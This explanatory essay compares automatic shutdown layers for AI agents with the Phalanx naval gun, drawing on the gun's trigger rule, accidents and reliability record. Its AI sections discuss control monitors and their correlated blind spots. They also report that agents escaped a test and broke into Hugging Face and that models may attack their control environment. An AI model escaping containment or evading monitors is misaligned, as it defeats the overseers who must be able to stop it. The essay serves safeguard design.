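# Automatic last-resort shutdown for AI agents: what the Phalanx ship-defence gun can and cannot teach

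## What is a last-resort shutdown layer, and why compare it with a ship's gun?

A last-resort shutdown layer is a mechanism that automatically stops an AI system once the other safeguards around it have failed. It follows fixed rules that people wrote beforehand, sits outside the system it stops, and acts without waiting for anyone's permission. Industry has long used such devices. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that refineries and chemical plants run safety systems that halt the process when conditions turn hazardous.

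Warships carry a similar last resort, a radar-guided gun called Phalanx, which first went to sea in 1980 on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. National Security Journal describes it as a self-contained unit that finds, tracks and fires on targets automatically, and as the last line of defence against anti-ship missiles. A missile comes within the gun's short range only after the ship's long-range missiles and decoys have failed to stop it. The gun then fires by fixed rules at whatever behaves like an incoming missile. An AI system that acts on its own poses a similar problem, because its other safeguards may fail and there may then be no time to consult anyone. The idea of a last-resort shutdown layer is to stop the system automatically in that case.

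### Agents, learned controllers and fixed rules

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending requests or spending money. A travel assistant is an agent if it compares flights, picks a hotel and charges the user's credit card, but not if it only lists flights. The agents that companies run combine a language model (a program that has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it) with tools, login credentials and cloud computers. Their mistakes have direct effects. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that an agent can liquidate a portfolio or erase a filesystem.

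AI agents are one kind of learned controller, a system that chooses actions based on its training rather than on rules a person wrote. Some cars, for example, keep to their lane with the help of a neural network. Engineers fed the network recorded driving and adjusted it until its output came close to what they wanted. Training lets a controller cope with situations that no rule-writer would have listed, but it also makes the controller's behaviour hard to guarantee, and tests show only how it behaved in the cases somebody thought to test. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, observe that the mathematical nature of neural networks makes their safety difficult to prove. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that opaque decision-making makes it harder for people to anticipate failures or learn from them afterwards.

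A household circuit breaker cuts the current above a fixed value, whether the current is feeding a kettle or a fire. Anyone can read the rule, and an electrician can test it at the threshold. *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* (Ewing, 2026) argues that AI agents need a layer of equally rigid rules for real security, because the common guardrails around them are themselves probabilistic guesses. This is right but incomplete. A rigid rule can also be consistently wrong, as when a breaker with too low a threshold cuts the power every time someone uses the kettle.

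### Why the last layer should not share the faults of the others

Safety engineers usually stack several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once, a practice called defence in depth. It is often pictured as a row of slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. A ship's outer defences are long-range missiles and decoys, while an agent's are alignment training (which aims to make the system behave as its developers intend), isolation from other computers, and monitoring. *Putting up Bumpers*, a plan for making early human-level AI safe, relies on many "largely-independent lines of defense", including audits of a model's internal workings and monitoring after release.

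How much the stack is worth depends on whether its safeguards fail independently. In Dung and Mai's example, one safeguard that fails once in a hundred times leaves a risk of 1 in 100. Ten safeguards that each fail once in ten times leave a risk of 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent and harm requires all ten to fail. But if the ten always fail together, the risk is 1 in 10, which is ten times the risk with the single better safeguard.

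For a last layer the point is sharper still, because it matters only in the cases where everything before it has already failed:

P(harm gets through) = P(outer defences fail) × P(last layer fails, given that they have failed)

Suppose the outer defences miss one dangerous action in a hundred, and the last layer misses one in ten when tested by itself. If their failures are independent, one dangerous action in a thousand gets through both. But if the actions that get past the outer defences also tend to get past the last layer, so that it misses nine in ten of those that reach it, nine in a thousand get through. With no last layer, ten in a thousand would get through, yet the last layer could have the same test score in both cases.

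A 1961 accident shows how one event can disable several layers. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped a nuclear bomb that had four safety mechanisms. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, the fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, but the fourth held.

With AI, the common cause is more likely to be shared training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software that AI models write, defend and test. It argues that related models share blind spots, so the defender misses a flaw the builder introduces, and the tester doesn't look for it. It also cites evidence that different models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. A learned monitor in the last layer may therefore miss the same things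 as the learned monitor before it. A fixed rule about, say, network connections will also have faults, probably many, but they are unlikely to be the same ones. This is the main reason to hard-code the last layer.

A hard-coded rule is not necessarily independent, though. If it runs on a server the agent can break into, or relies on logs the agent can edit, one successful attack defeats both the agent's confinement and the rule. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* recommends controls that are "multiple, overlapping, and independent", and advises defenders to assume that models may attack the control environment.

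None of this makes the last layer the most important one. *The map of “Levels of defence” in AI safety*, an earlier forum essay that borrows its scheme from the nuclear industry, holds that most of the protection comes from the first level, alignment. That may well be true, and navies do not rely on Phalanx alone. The case for a last layer rests on Dung and Mai's narrower claim about research priorities, that a safeguard that fails in different conditions from the others can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

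### The vocabulary of stopping

Perez uses the red stop button beside an escalator to show that even one of the simplest shutdown devices can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is that nobody presses it when they should. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The other is that someone presses it for no reason, which can also injure people because the steps halt at once.

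An automatic system acts on a trigger rule, a fixed condition on observable facts, such as a sensor reading that means something has jammed an escalator's steps. It can make two kinds of error. A missed stop is a real danger that the rule did not catch. A false stop is a shutdown, or with a gun a shot, when there was no real danger. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A more sensitive sensor on the escalator would miss fewer accidents but halt more often for a dropped umbrella.

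Arming a system is separate from triggering it. A family arms its burglar alarm when leaving the house in the evening, and movement in the hallway triggers it at three in the morning. The siren sounds without anyone's approval because the family decided in advance that it should. Phalanx and a shutdown layer also rely on human judgement when they are armed, rather than when they are triggered.

The state in which a shutdown leaves the system also matters. A safe state is one in which people can leave the system without further harm. A stopped escalator is generally in a safe state, but an aircraft with its engines off at cruising height is not. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both wrong. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but as Perez complains, such provisions rarely specify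 what counts as one.

The safeguard can also break down, and it is fail-closed if its own breakdown blocks action instead of permitting it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviews Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who suggests building this into data-centre chips. A chip would run only if it received a message from the authorities every minute. The drawback is that a lost message would halt legitimate work.

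### What companies are building now

Advanced AI has no single off button because powerful systems run across many computers, so companies are building layers of emergency stops instead, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026). OpenAI overhauled its procedures after its agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now checks agents' written reasoning and pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the eventual aim as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Anthropic has concentrated on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. Of 40 simulated attacks described in a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6,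 monitors caught 8 in all ten trials and 20 in none, according to Axios. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator block the credentials of one agent or of a whole company account. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid licence.

These stops still differ from Phalanx. At OpenAI, a learned monitor raises the alarm and people act on it, and at MuleSoft an operator gives the order. The chip licence is a fixed rule, but it responds to missing permission, not to anything the agent does. The closest match is probably a system OpenAI says it is still working on, which would end an evaluation if the staff it pages do not answer within a short time.

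Perez analysed 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that the system was not stopped in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was usually legal or institutional authority for informational and economic harms, and mostly the technical means for agents. Two language models coded the incidents, so the proportions are approximate. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give the Department of Homeland Security authority to order a company to shut a model down. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the bill involves no physical switch.

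How hard a shutdown is depends on how far the dangerous activity has spread. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and that a global one is almost impossible. Phalanx defends one ship, and a shutdown layer modelled on it would guard one owner's systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that even a local shutdown works only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard.

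### The comparison, row by row

No published work appears to develop the comparison between Phalanx and a shutdown layer for agents, so the argument still needs testing. Writers on AI have used air and missile defences to make other points. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) starts from Aegis, a larger ship-defence system, and the airliner that an Aegis cruiser shot down by mistake, but its lessons are mostly about how people and machines should work together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites a US missile-defence system that destroyed a British plane in 2003 as a warning against inflexible automatic mechanisms. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) names Phalanx itself, but as a precedent for autonomous weapons. Two of these three works discuss mistaken firings that killed people, the equivalent of a false shutdown, which is reason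 enough to make the comparison carefully.

| | On the ship | Around an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | The ship and its crew | The computers, data, money and people that the agent's actions can affect |
| The danger | An incoming missile | A harmful action |
| Outer defences | Long-range missiles and decoys | Alignment training, isolation and monitoring |
| Where the last layer acts | The engagement zone: the region of space within which the gun may fire | The protected boundary: the connections, credentials and resources whose unauthorised use trips the layer |
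| The last-resort act | Gunfire | Shutdown |
| Where the danger comes from | An outsider | The owner's own working system |

The row about where the danger comes from is the oddest. The gun fires at an intruder that has no legitimate reason to be near the ship. The shutdown layer stops an agent that its owner bought, put to work and may have been relying on a minute earlier. The agent holds its credentials because somebody issued them, and its harmful action may closely resemble the useful one before it. A company that halts its own agent also loses work and perhaps ground to competitors, whereas a captain has no reason to want the missile to survive. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," even in the simple case where the switch is trivial to build.

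## How does Phalanx decide to fire?

Phalanx decides whether to fire at an object based on the object's position and speed. Two radars take these measurements, a computer checks them against a short fixed rule, and a six-barrelled gun shoots. All of this is on one mount weighing about six tonnes. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), no other close-in weapon in service carries out every step by itself, from searching for a target to checking the damage.

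The need for such a gun became clear in October 1967, when three Soviet-designed missiles fired from Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat. According to a technical essay on NavWeaps, a reference website for naval weapons, navies had until then prepared to shoot down piloted aircraft, and their warships had no defence against a small, fast missile flying low over the water.

### One engagement from start to finish

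Suppose a missile is flying towards a ship at 600 miles an hour, or about 268 metres a second, and the crew has put the gun in automatic mode. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a presentation for the manufacturer Raytheon, divides the gun's response into six stages: search, assign, track, recommend fire, gun fire and kill assessment.

The search radar on the original model turns ninety times a minute, so it scans the missile every two-thirds of a second. The missile travels about 180 metres between scans. The radar filters out echoes from stationary objects, which helps it find a small object against a coastline. In trials aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, the gun detected missile-sized targets near islands despite heavy jamming.

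The radar first detects the missile about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) away. The computer then starts a track, a running record of the missile's position, course and speed, and checks the track against the trigger rule. If several objects qualify, the computer ranks them. It can process up to six at once. Guns of this type generally engage the most imminent threat first, according to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute.

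At about 5 nautical miles, the tracking radar locks onto the target. Its beam covers a much smaller patch of sky than the search radar's but measures position far more precisely. The mount's power consumption then rises from 18 kilowatts in search to 70 in track, according to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024).

When the missile is close enough, the computer recommends fire, and in automatic mode the gun shoots without further permission, at up to 75 rounds a second. The rounds are solid metal darts with no explosive, so they have to hit the missile itself.

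The gun uses a technique called closed-loop spotting. The radar tracks the outgoing rounds as well as the incoming missile, and the computer works out the angle by which the rounds are missing and swings the gun to reduce it. A gun that relied on calculation alone would carry any error, such as a slightly bent mounting or a wrong guess about the wind, through the whole burst. Phalanx can correct the error without anyone knowing its cause, because the computer only has to measure the miss. The NavWeaps essay says the third round out of the barrel is usually on target. If so, that accuracy comes from the initial aim, since three rounds leave the gun in 0.04 seconds, too soon for any correction.

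The computer counts the missile as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar because it has blown up or hit the sea, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as its airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next target or stops firing. The computer uses the same radar to decide whether to shoot and whether the missile is destroyed, so a radar fault can make both decisions wrong.

### The trigger rule

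An object must meet three conditions before the gun will engage it, according to the NavWeaps essay:

1. It is getting closer to the ship. The computer discards anything outbound.
2. It could manoeuvre to hit the ship, judging by its heading and speed.
3. Its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can adjust.

SIPRI words the second condition more narrowly, as whether the object will hit the ship if it follows its predicted path. This leaves out an aircraft that would pass a kilometre to one side but could still turn towards the ship, which the broader version includes. SIPRI cites the NavWeaps essay as its source, so the essay's broader version is probably right. It also makes more sense against missiles, some of which weave as they approach.

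None of the conditions concerns what the object is. Many air-defence systems send out a radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. Phalanx does not recognise the answer, and SIPRI notes that such equipment is uncommon on close-in weapons. Even if it did, the challenge could only confirm friends, because an aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder.

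Suppose the operator has set the speed limits at 100 and 1,000 metres a second. A gull and the ship's own helicopter are too slow to qualify. An airliner flying away from the ship fails the first condition. But a friendly fighter flying straight at the ship at 200 metres a second meets all three, as a missile would. People have to prevent that shot, either by keeping the pilot away from the ship or by keeping the gun out of automatic mode.

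Such a crude rule is workable at sea because few harmless things near a warship move like a missile. Land is busier, so the army version of Phalanx, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, needs more safeguards. Martin lists positive identification of targets and programmable sectors where the gun must not fire among the requirements for defending a site on land. The army version also fires rounds that destroy themselves if they miss, because the navy's solid darts could kill someone when they fell. Newer naval models can also engage small boats and slow aircraft, which are harder to tell from innocent traffic. RTX's *Last line of defense* describes control stations where operators can look at these targets and identify them before the gun engages.

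The engagement zone limits the damage a wrong decision can do, because its outer edge is only a few kilometres from the ship. Software and mechanical stops keep the gun from firing into the ship's own structure, and the mechanical stops work even when the computer has misjudged the target.

### How much time the gun has

NavWeaps lists the gun's maximum effective range as 1,490 metres. A missile flying at 268 metres a second covers that distance in about 5.6 seconds. The earliest guns took up to half a second to reach their full rate of fire, nearly a tenth of that time.

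Not all of the 5.6 seconds is useful, because a missile that breaks up very close to the ship can still hit it as wreckage. Naval Gazing, a naval history site, reports that the original specification required a "keep-out range" of 230 yards, or 210 metres. That leaves about 4.8 seconds between the edge of the effective range and the last point at which the gun should have finished its work. The whole approach looks like this:

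| Distance from the ship | Time until impact | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5 km | 69 seconds | The search radar detects the missile |
| About 9 km | 34 seconds | The tracking radar locks on |
| 3.6 km or 2 km | 13 or 7 seconds | The gun opens fire (published figures differ) |
| 1.49 km | 5.6 seconds | The missile enters the gun's effective range |
| 210 m | 0.8 seconds | The missile reaches the keep-out range |

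The two figures for the range at which Phalanx opens fire are hard to reconcile. NavWeaps gives 3.6 kilometres for a model introduced in 1988, while other accounts give about 2 kilometres. The rounds leave the barrel at 1,113 metres a second, so they need at least 1.3 seconds to cover the effective range of 1,490 metres, and the missile comes some 360 metres closer in that time. A gun that opens fire at just under 2 kilometres therefore lands its first rounds as the missile enters the effective range. Opening fire at 3.6 kilometres would use ammunition on shots less likely to hit, though it might give the radar more time to correct the aim. The effective range also depends on the ammunition, and newer, heavier rounds extend it. The Federation of American Scientists' page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists the range as classified, so the public numbers are best treated as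 approximate.

The case for automatic fire depends on this timetable, but it is easy to overstate. An operator who waited until the missile was within effective range would have almost no time to understand the display and press a button. But the radar may have been tracking the missile for a minute by then, and an alert crew could have approved the shot in advance. There is less time if the missile is faster or the radar detects it late. At twice the speed of sound, roughly 680 metres a second, a missile covers the effective range in 2.2 seconds and the distance from first detection in 27 seconds. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for a US Navy weapons laboratory, describes the gun as built to respond faster than humans can react. That description fits the worst cases, which are the ones a last layer of defence exists to handle.

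Ammunition is another limit. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of firing at 75 rounds a second. Firing throughout one missile's 5.6-second approach would use about 420 rounds, so a full magazine covers three such approaches and part of a fourth. Reloading took two men 10 to 30 minutes on the first model and takes just under five minutes on later ones.

If several missiles arrive together, time runs out before the ammunition does. Bradford (1992), in *The Theoretical Layered Air-Defence Capability of a Ship*, assumed in a study for Australia's defence research organisation that each gun mount could engage only one missile in an attack. For two missiles coming from the same direction at a ship with short-range defensive missiles and one gun, Bradford's formula is:

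P(both destroyed) = p² + 2p(1 − p) × a × c

Here p is the chance that the ship's missiles destroy any one attacker, a is the chance that the gun can point in the right direction, and c is the chance that it destroys an attacker it fires at. The first term is the chance that the missiles destroy both attackers, and the second is the chance that one gets past them and the gun destroys it. Phalanx can turn through about 300 of the 360 degrees around it, so a is about 0.83. If p is 0.8 and c is 0.7, numbers chosen only for illustration, the ship destroys both attackers 64 percent of the time without the gun and 83 percent of the time with it. A second gun raises the figure to 88 percent.

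Under these assumptions, a ship with a single gun is certain to be hit in the 4 percent of attacks where both missiles get past the outer defences. The formula also overstates the protection the gun adds if the missiles that get through tend to be the fast or weaving ones.

### Standby, manual and automatic

The gun has three main modes. In standby, it does not engage targets. In manual, it searches for, evaluates and tracks targets by itself, then recommends firing, but an operator must take the shot. In automatic, it also fires by itself, although the operator can still override it.

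Even a captain can be wrong about which mode the gun is in. After two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, its captain said the gun had been in manual. In that mode it would not have fired but should have given an alarm, according to an official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. The official investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) later released, found that the gun was in standby throughout the attack.

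In automatic mode, arming is the main human decision. According to SIPRI, a commander decides whether to activate the system and can stop it at any time. The commander judges the general situation, such as whether an attack is likely and whether friendly aircraft are due back, and the operator can adjust the speed limits to suit it. Neither decides whether the gun fires at a particular object. Early mounts had a crew of three, but later ones may have only one person at a monitoring station.

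*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, describes the human role during an engagement in automatic mode as a veto with a time limit. An object approaching at 268 metres a second takes about twenty seconds to get from where the tracking radar locks on to the earlier of the two opening ranges. That is long enough to cancel the shot if someone already knows that the object is a friendly aircraft, but hardly long enough to find out. The study argues that even when the rules require human approval, the system works so fast that approval can become only a brief chance to object. An operator with seconds to decide has little to go on except the computer's recommendation, so manual mode offers less protection than its name implies.

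### What the gun needs from the ship

The mount bolts onto the deck and needs a clear circle 5.5 metres across. The ship supplies electricity, its compass heading and about 75 litres of sea water a minute to cool the electronics. The mount carries its own radars, computer and ammunition. According to FAS, the gun can engage a missile without help from any other system on board.

That independence makes Phalanx useful as a last layer. If a software fault disables the ship's main radar, the crew may be unable to aim the long-range missiles, but Phalanx can still find the target with its own radar.

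The separation is incomplete, because a hit that cuts the power or cooling water can disable the gun along with everything else. A disabled gun lets the missile through, so Phalanx is not fail-closed. An independent system can also break down on its own. NavWeaps cites a Navy database that put the gun's availability at 72 to 81 percent in the late 1990s. On those figures, a ship with one mount would have had no working last layer of defence about a quarter of the time.

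The Navy has also reduced Phalanx's separation from other ship systems. It first deployed Phalanx as a standalone defence, before the larger Aegis combat system was fully operational, and has since connected the two on many ships. Nicholas Fronzo, the Aegis programme director at the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, told Kunstmann that having a "reliable, available, independent defense system" was still a key component. FAS describes a version in which the ship's command system controls the gun's sensors, its mode and the doctrine for its use. The connection lets the ship coordinate its weapons and pass targets to the gun, but it also means that a fault in the command system could affect the ship's last layer of defence.

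### The design principles

Without the radar and the ammunition, the design comes down to five principles:

1. The trigger rule depends on a few quantities that an instrument can measure, and leaves out identity and intent.
2. The rule applies only within a small zone, where harmless things seldom behave like the danger.
3. The last layer has its own sensors, computer and means of acting, so it can work when the systems before it have failed.
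4. A person arms it in advance, and nobody has to approve the individual shot.
5. It measures the result of its own action and keeps correcting until the danger has stopped.

The principles depend on one another. A rule this crude would be unacceptable in a zone full of ordinary traffic, and no sensible captain would arm the gun there. Correction works only if the result of firing shows up within a fraction of a second and the target is still there for the next round.

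## What does the gun's service record show?

Phalanx has rarely had to do its job. NavWeaps counts about 900 guns built by February 2007 for the navies of 22 countries, yet few of them have ever fired at an enemy missile. In six well-documented events the gun either fired at a target or should have:

| Ship and date | Setting | What the gun faced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Antrim, February 1983 | Firing exercise | A target drone | The gun hit the drone, but wreckage struck the ship and killed one person |
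| USS Stark, May 1987 | Patrol, gun in standby | Two Iraqi missiles | The gun did not fire, and 37 sailors died |
| USS El Paso, October 1989 | Firing exercise | A drone it had already hit | Rounds struck USS Iwo Jima and killed one officer |
| USS Jarrett, February 1991 | War, gun in automatic | A cloud of radar decoys | Rounds struck USS Missouri, without injuries |
| Yugiri (Japan), June 1996 | Exercise, on an officer's order | An aircraft towing a target | The aircraft crashed, and both crew ejected safely |
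| USS Gravely, January 2024 | Combat | A Houthi cruise missile | The gun destroyed the missile |

### USS Stark: a gun that nobody had armed

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The United States was not a party to the war between Iraq and Iran, and Iraq later apologised for the attack as a mistake. The crew had known about the aircraft for about an hour before it fired.

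The U.S. Navy investigation reconstructed how the crew spent that hour. At 20:50 the gun's operator left his post to go to the toilet. At 21:03 a sailor asked permission to radio a warning to the aircraft, and the officer in charge of the operations room told him to wait. At 21:05 the aircraft turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles (60 kilometres) away, and nobody noticed. The aircraft fired its first missile at 21:07 and its second at 21:08, at about the time the ship sent its first warning. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second within half a minute.

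The captain said that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. This was a reasonable worry in general. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, and an aircraft flying fast towards a ship can satisfy the trigger rule just as a missile does. But the worry doesn't explain why the gun was in standby rather than manual. Navy Matters (2025), a blog critical of the Navy's leadership, also points out that the Iraqi fighter was many miles beyond the gun's range. In automatic, Phalanx could have fired at the missiles but not at the aircraft that launched them.

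The investigators blamed the crew's poor readiness. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes their finding that the operations-room team's "anti-air warfare readiness had disintegrated". The captain believed the ship was at a higher state of alert than the officers on watch did. Nobody armed the chaff launchers, which release clouds of metal strips to confuse a missile's radar, until seconds before the first impact. The man listening for hostile radar signals had silenced his console's missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily. Three days earlier, another Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The destroyer's crew demanded identification at 39 miles, turned the ship side-on, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff.

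Reports that the mount was faulty or obstructed also have some basis. The gun had intermittently failed one of its self-tests, and technicians later traced the fault to a misconnected wire in the circuit that measures its elevation. The captain knew about the failures but did not report the gun as defective. A replacement for the suspect part was on order, and his combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in "battle short", a setting that overrides the gun's protective cutoffs. The crew had not test-fired the gun for eight weeks, although they were supposed to do so monthly, and they wrongly believed they could fire it only in an approved gunnery area. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the arc the gun could cover. A turn would have given the gun a clear shot, but the ship held its course.

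Arming the gun was therefore necessary but might not have been enough. The U.S. Naval Institute judges that Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship, and finds no evidence that it was out of action. That is probably the fairest reading, although the gun had a wiring fault and had not been test-fired recently, which made it hard to rely on.

The Stark attack also shows a weakness in the idea of an independent last layer. Because the officers on watch assumed the Iraqi aircraft would fly harmlessly past, they left the chaff unarmed, the ship's missiles unused and the gun in standby. The gun's hardware was separate from the outer defences, but the same few people decided whether to switch it on.

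At least one crew later made the opposite choice. After a missile came near two American warships in February 1988, an officer said Phalanx had been set to fire automatically if the missile approached, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*. Navy Matters recommends making automatic fire the default in any war zone and accepting the occasional loss of a friendly aircraft.

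### Shots at the wrong target

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was supporting the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait, with Jarrett's Phalanx in automatic mode. Missouri launched chaff, and Jarrett's gun fired a short burst at the cloud. Missouri was two to three miles away in the line of fire, and about four rounds hit it. The Department of Defense's *TAB H*, a review of friendly-fire incidents in the war, reports that one round went through thin metal and a guest cabin, and the others bounced off.

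Accounts differ on whether a missile was in the air when Jarrett's gun fired. The Department of Defense places the burst during an attack in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two separate events. It says the Silkworm came just before five in the morning, and Jarrett's gun did not fire because the missile was out of range. The burst came that afternoon, after the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited and warned the other ships of a likely missile.

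The afternoon version is more detailed and perhaps more likely. The Department of Defense relied partly on the memory of a former Missouri officer. The official ship's history, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, gives the speed and height of the morning missile but mentions no Phalanx fire. It also leaves out the afternoon alarm, so the lack of any mention of Phalanx fire proves little, and the question remains open.

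In both versions, one ship's outer defence set off another ship's last layer. The trigger rule should have prevented this, because chaff drifts on the wind far more slowly than any missile. The Department of Defense attributes the shot to an unspecified "anomaly" in the gun. The spreading strips may have produced a confusing echo that gave the radar a false speed reading, in which case the fault was in the measurement and not the rule.

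The accident also shows that, although the small engagement zone restricts what the gun may shoot at, anything behind the target may still be in danger. NavWeaps gives the maximum range of the gun's rounds as 5,500 metres, nearly four times their effective range.

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a radar target during a gunnery exercise in the Pacific. The gun either locked onto the aircraft from the start or picked up the target and then followed the cable to the aircraft. The trigger rule could not distinguish the aircraft from the target, because it does not use identity and both were moving at the same speed on nearly the same course. Safety depended on a person holding fire until the aircraft had left the engagement zone. The investigation concluded that Yugiri's gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early.

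Human approval therefore did not prevent the worse of these two accidents. Jarrett's gun fired without human approval, while Yugiri's fired on an officer's order. The officer could tell an aircraft from a target, which the gun could not, but this did not prevent the accident because he misjudged when to fire.

### Hitting the right target and still causing harm

On 10 February 1983, in an exercise off the American east coast, USS Antrim's gun worked as its designers intended and hit a target drone close to the ship. The wreckage bounced off the sea and struck Antrim, and the drone's leftover fuel started a fire. A civilian instructor on board died. When a fast object breaks up, the pieces keep most of its speed, so a hit very close to the ship may come too late, even though the gun's computer would count it as a success.

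On 13 October 1989, also in an exercise off the east coast, USS El Paso's gun hit a drone, which began to fall towards the sea. The gun still treated the falling drone as a threat and fired at it again. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing one officer and injuring a petty officer.

The El Paso case shows a weakness in how the gun detects a successful hit. A drone that falls in one piece may not vanish from the radar or change course abruptly for some seconds, during which the gun may keep firing. The rule for ceasing fire therefore needs as much care as the rule for opening fire. A cap on the length of each burst would reduce the risk of firing too long, but the gun would sometimes stop too soon. According to NavWeaps, the model introduced in 1988 matched the burst to the type of target, although the purpose was to save ammunition.

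Phalanx has even fired with no target. On 5 May 1994, USS Lake Erie's gun shot two rounds over Pearl Harbor while the ship was at its berth. Sailors were testing the firing circuit, and nobody had properly checked the ammunition drive for leftover rounds. The Navy believes the two rounds landed on an undeveloped mountainside.

Each of the accidents that killed someone or brought down an aircraft happened during an exercise. Crews fire the gun far more often in practice than in combat, and exercises deliberately put targets, aircraft and other ships close together. People who test any last-resort defence with live fire will face some of the same risk.

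### A success in combat

On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. It came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down, and there were no injuries or damage. At 600 miles an hour, a missile a mile away is six seconds from impact. This was the first time a Phalanx had shot down a Houthi missile, and it is the clearest evidence that the gun can work in combat as designed.

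The first two land-based guns reached Iraq in May 2005, and NavWeaps cites reports that they shot down mortar rounds. This supports the gun's basic method, although a mortar shell is an easier case for a fixed rule because it follows a predictable curve and nobody steers it.

An armed gun can also succeed by not firing. During the morning attack of 25 February 1991, Missouri's crew switched its four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, and according to The War Zone none of them fired. British missiles destroyed the Silkworm missile, and the guns harmed nobody. Periods when armed guns don't fire seldom enter the public record, because there is nothing to investigate.

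### Perfect trials and broken guns

Phalanx's record in trials is much better than its record in service. The first prototype, installed on USS King in 1973, needed more work. In 1975 the Navy mounted another on the empty hulk of the former destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham and fired several kinds of missile at the ship. The gun destroyed every missile before it hit. In the 1977 trials the gun also exceeded the Navy's requirements for reliability and maintenance.

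A perfect score in a small trial is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the Navy had fired ten missiles at the hulk. A gun that misses a quarter of its targets would still destroy all ten in about one trial in eighteen, since 0.75 to the tenth power is about 0.056. Trials also take place when everyone expects an attack and technicians have just checked the gun. Three days before the attack on Stark, the Navy tested a sister ship and a larger cruiser against simulated Exocets. Even in these tests, the ships' sensors sometimes lost track of the incoming missile, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

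In ordinary service the gun was often out of order. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the share of time that each version was available for use:

| Version | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (Block 0) | 71% | 82% | 68% |
| First Block 1 model | 80% | 78% | 81% |
| Later Block 1 models and Block 1A | 72% | 77% | 73% |

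The range of 72 to 81 percent that NavWeaps quotes covers only the newer guns. Across all versions the range was 68 to 82 percent, and only three of the nine figures reached the Navy's standard of 80 percent. The causes GAO lists include late overhauls, hydraulic faults, missing spare parts and inexperienced crews. GAO also found that the Navy's computer models of ship defence assumed perfect weather, equipment that was always available and crews that never made mistakes.

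Part of the trouble was financial. *Optimizing Phalanx Weapon System Life-Cycle Support* (Apte, 2004) describes a cycle that had lasted at least ten years, in which expensive repairs to broken guns led to budget cuts, and the cuts reduced the routine maintenance that would have prevented the next breakdown. The cost of owning the guns rose by 53 percent between 1998 and 2002. A last layer of defence is probably easy to neglect, because in most years nobody needs it and a broken one makes no visible difference.

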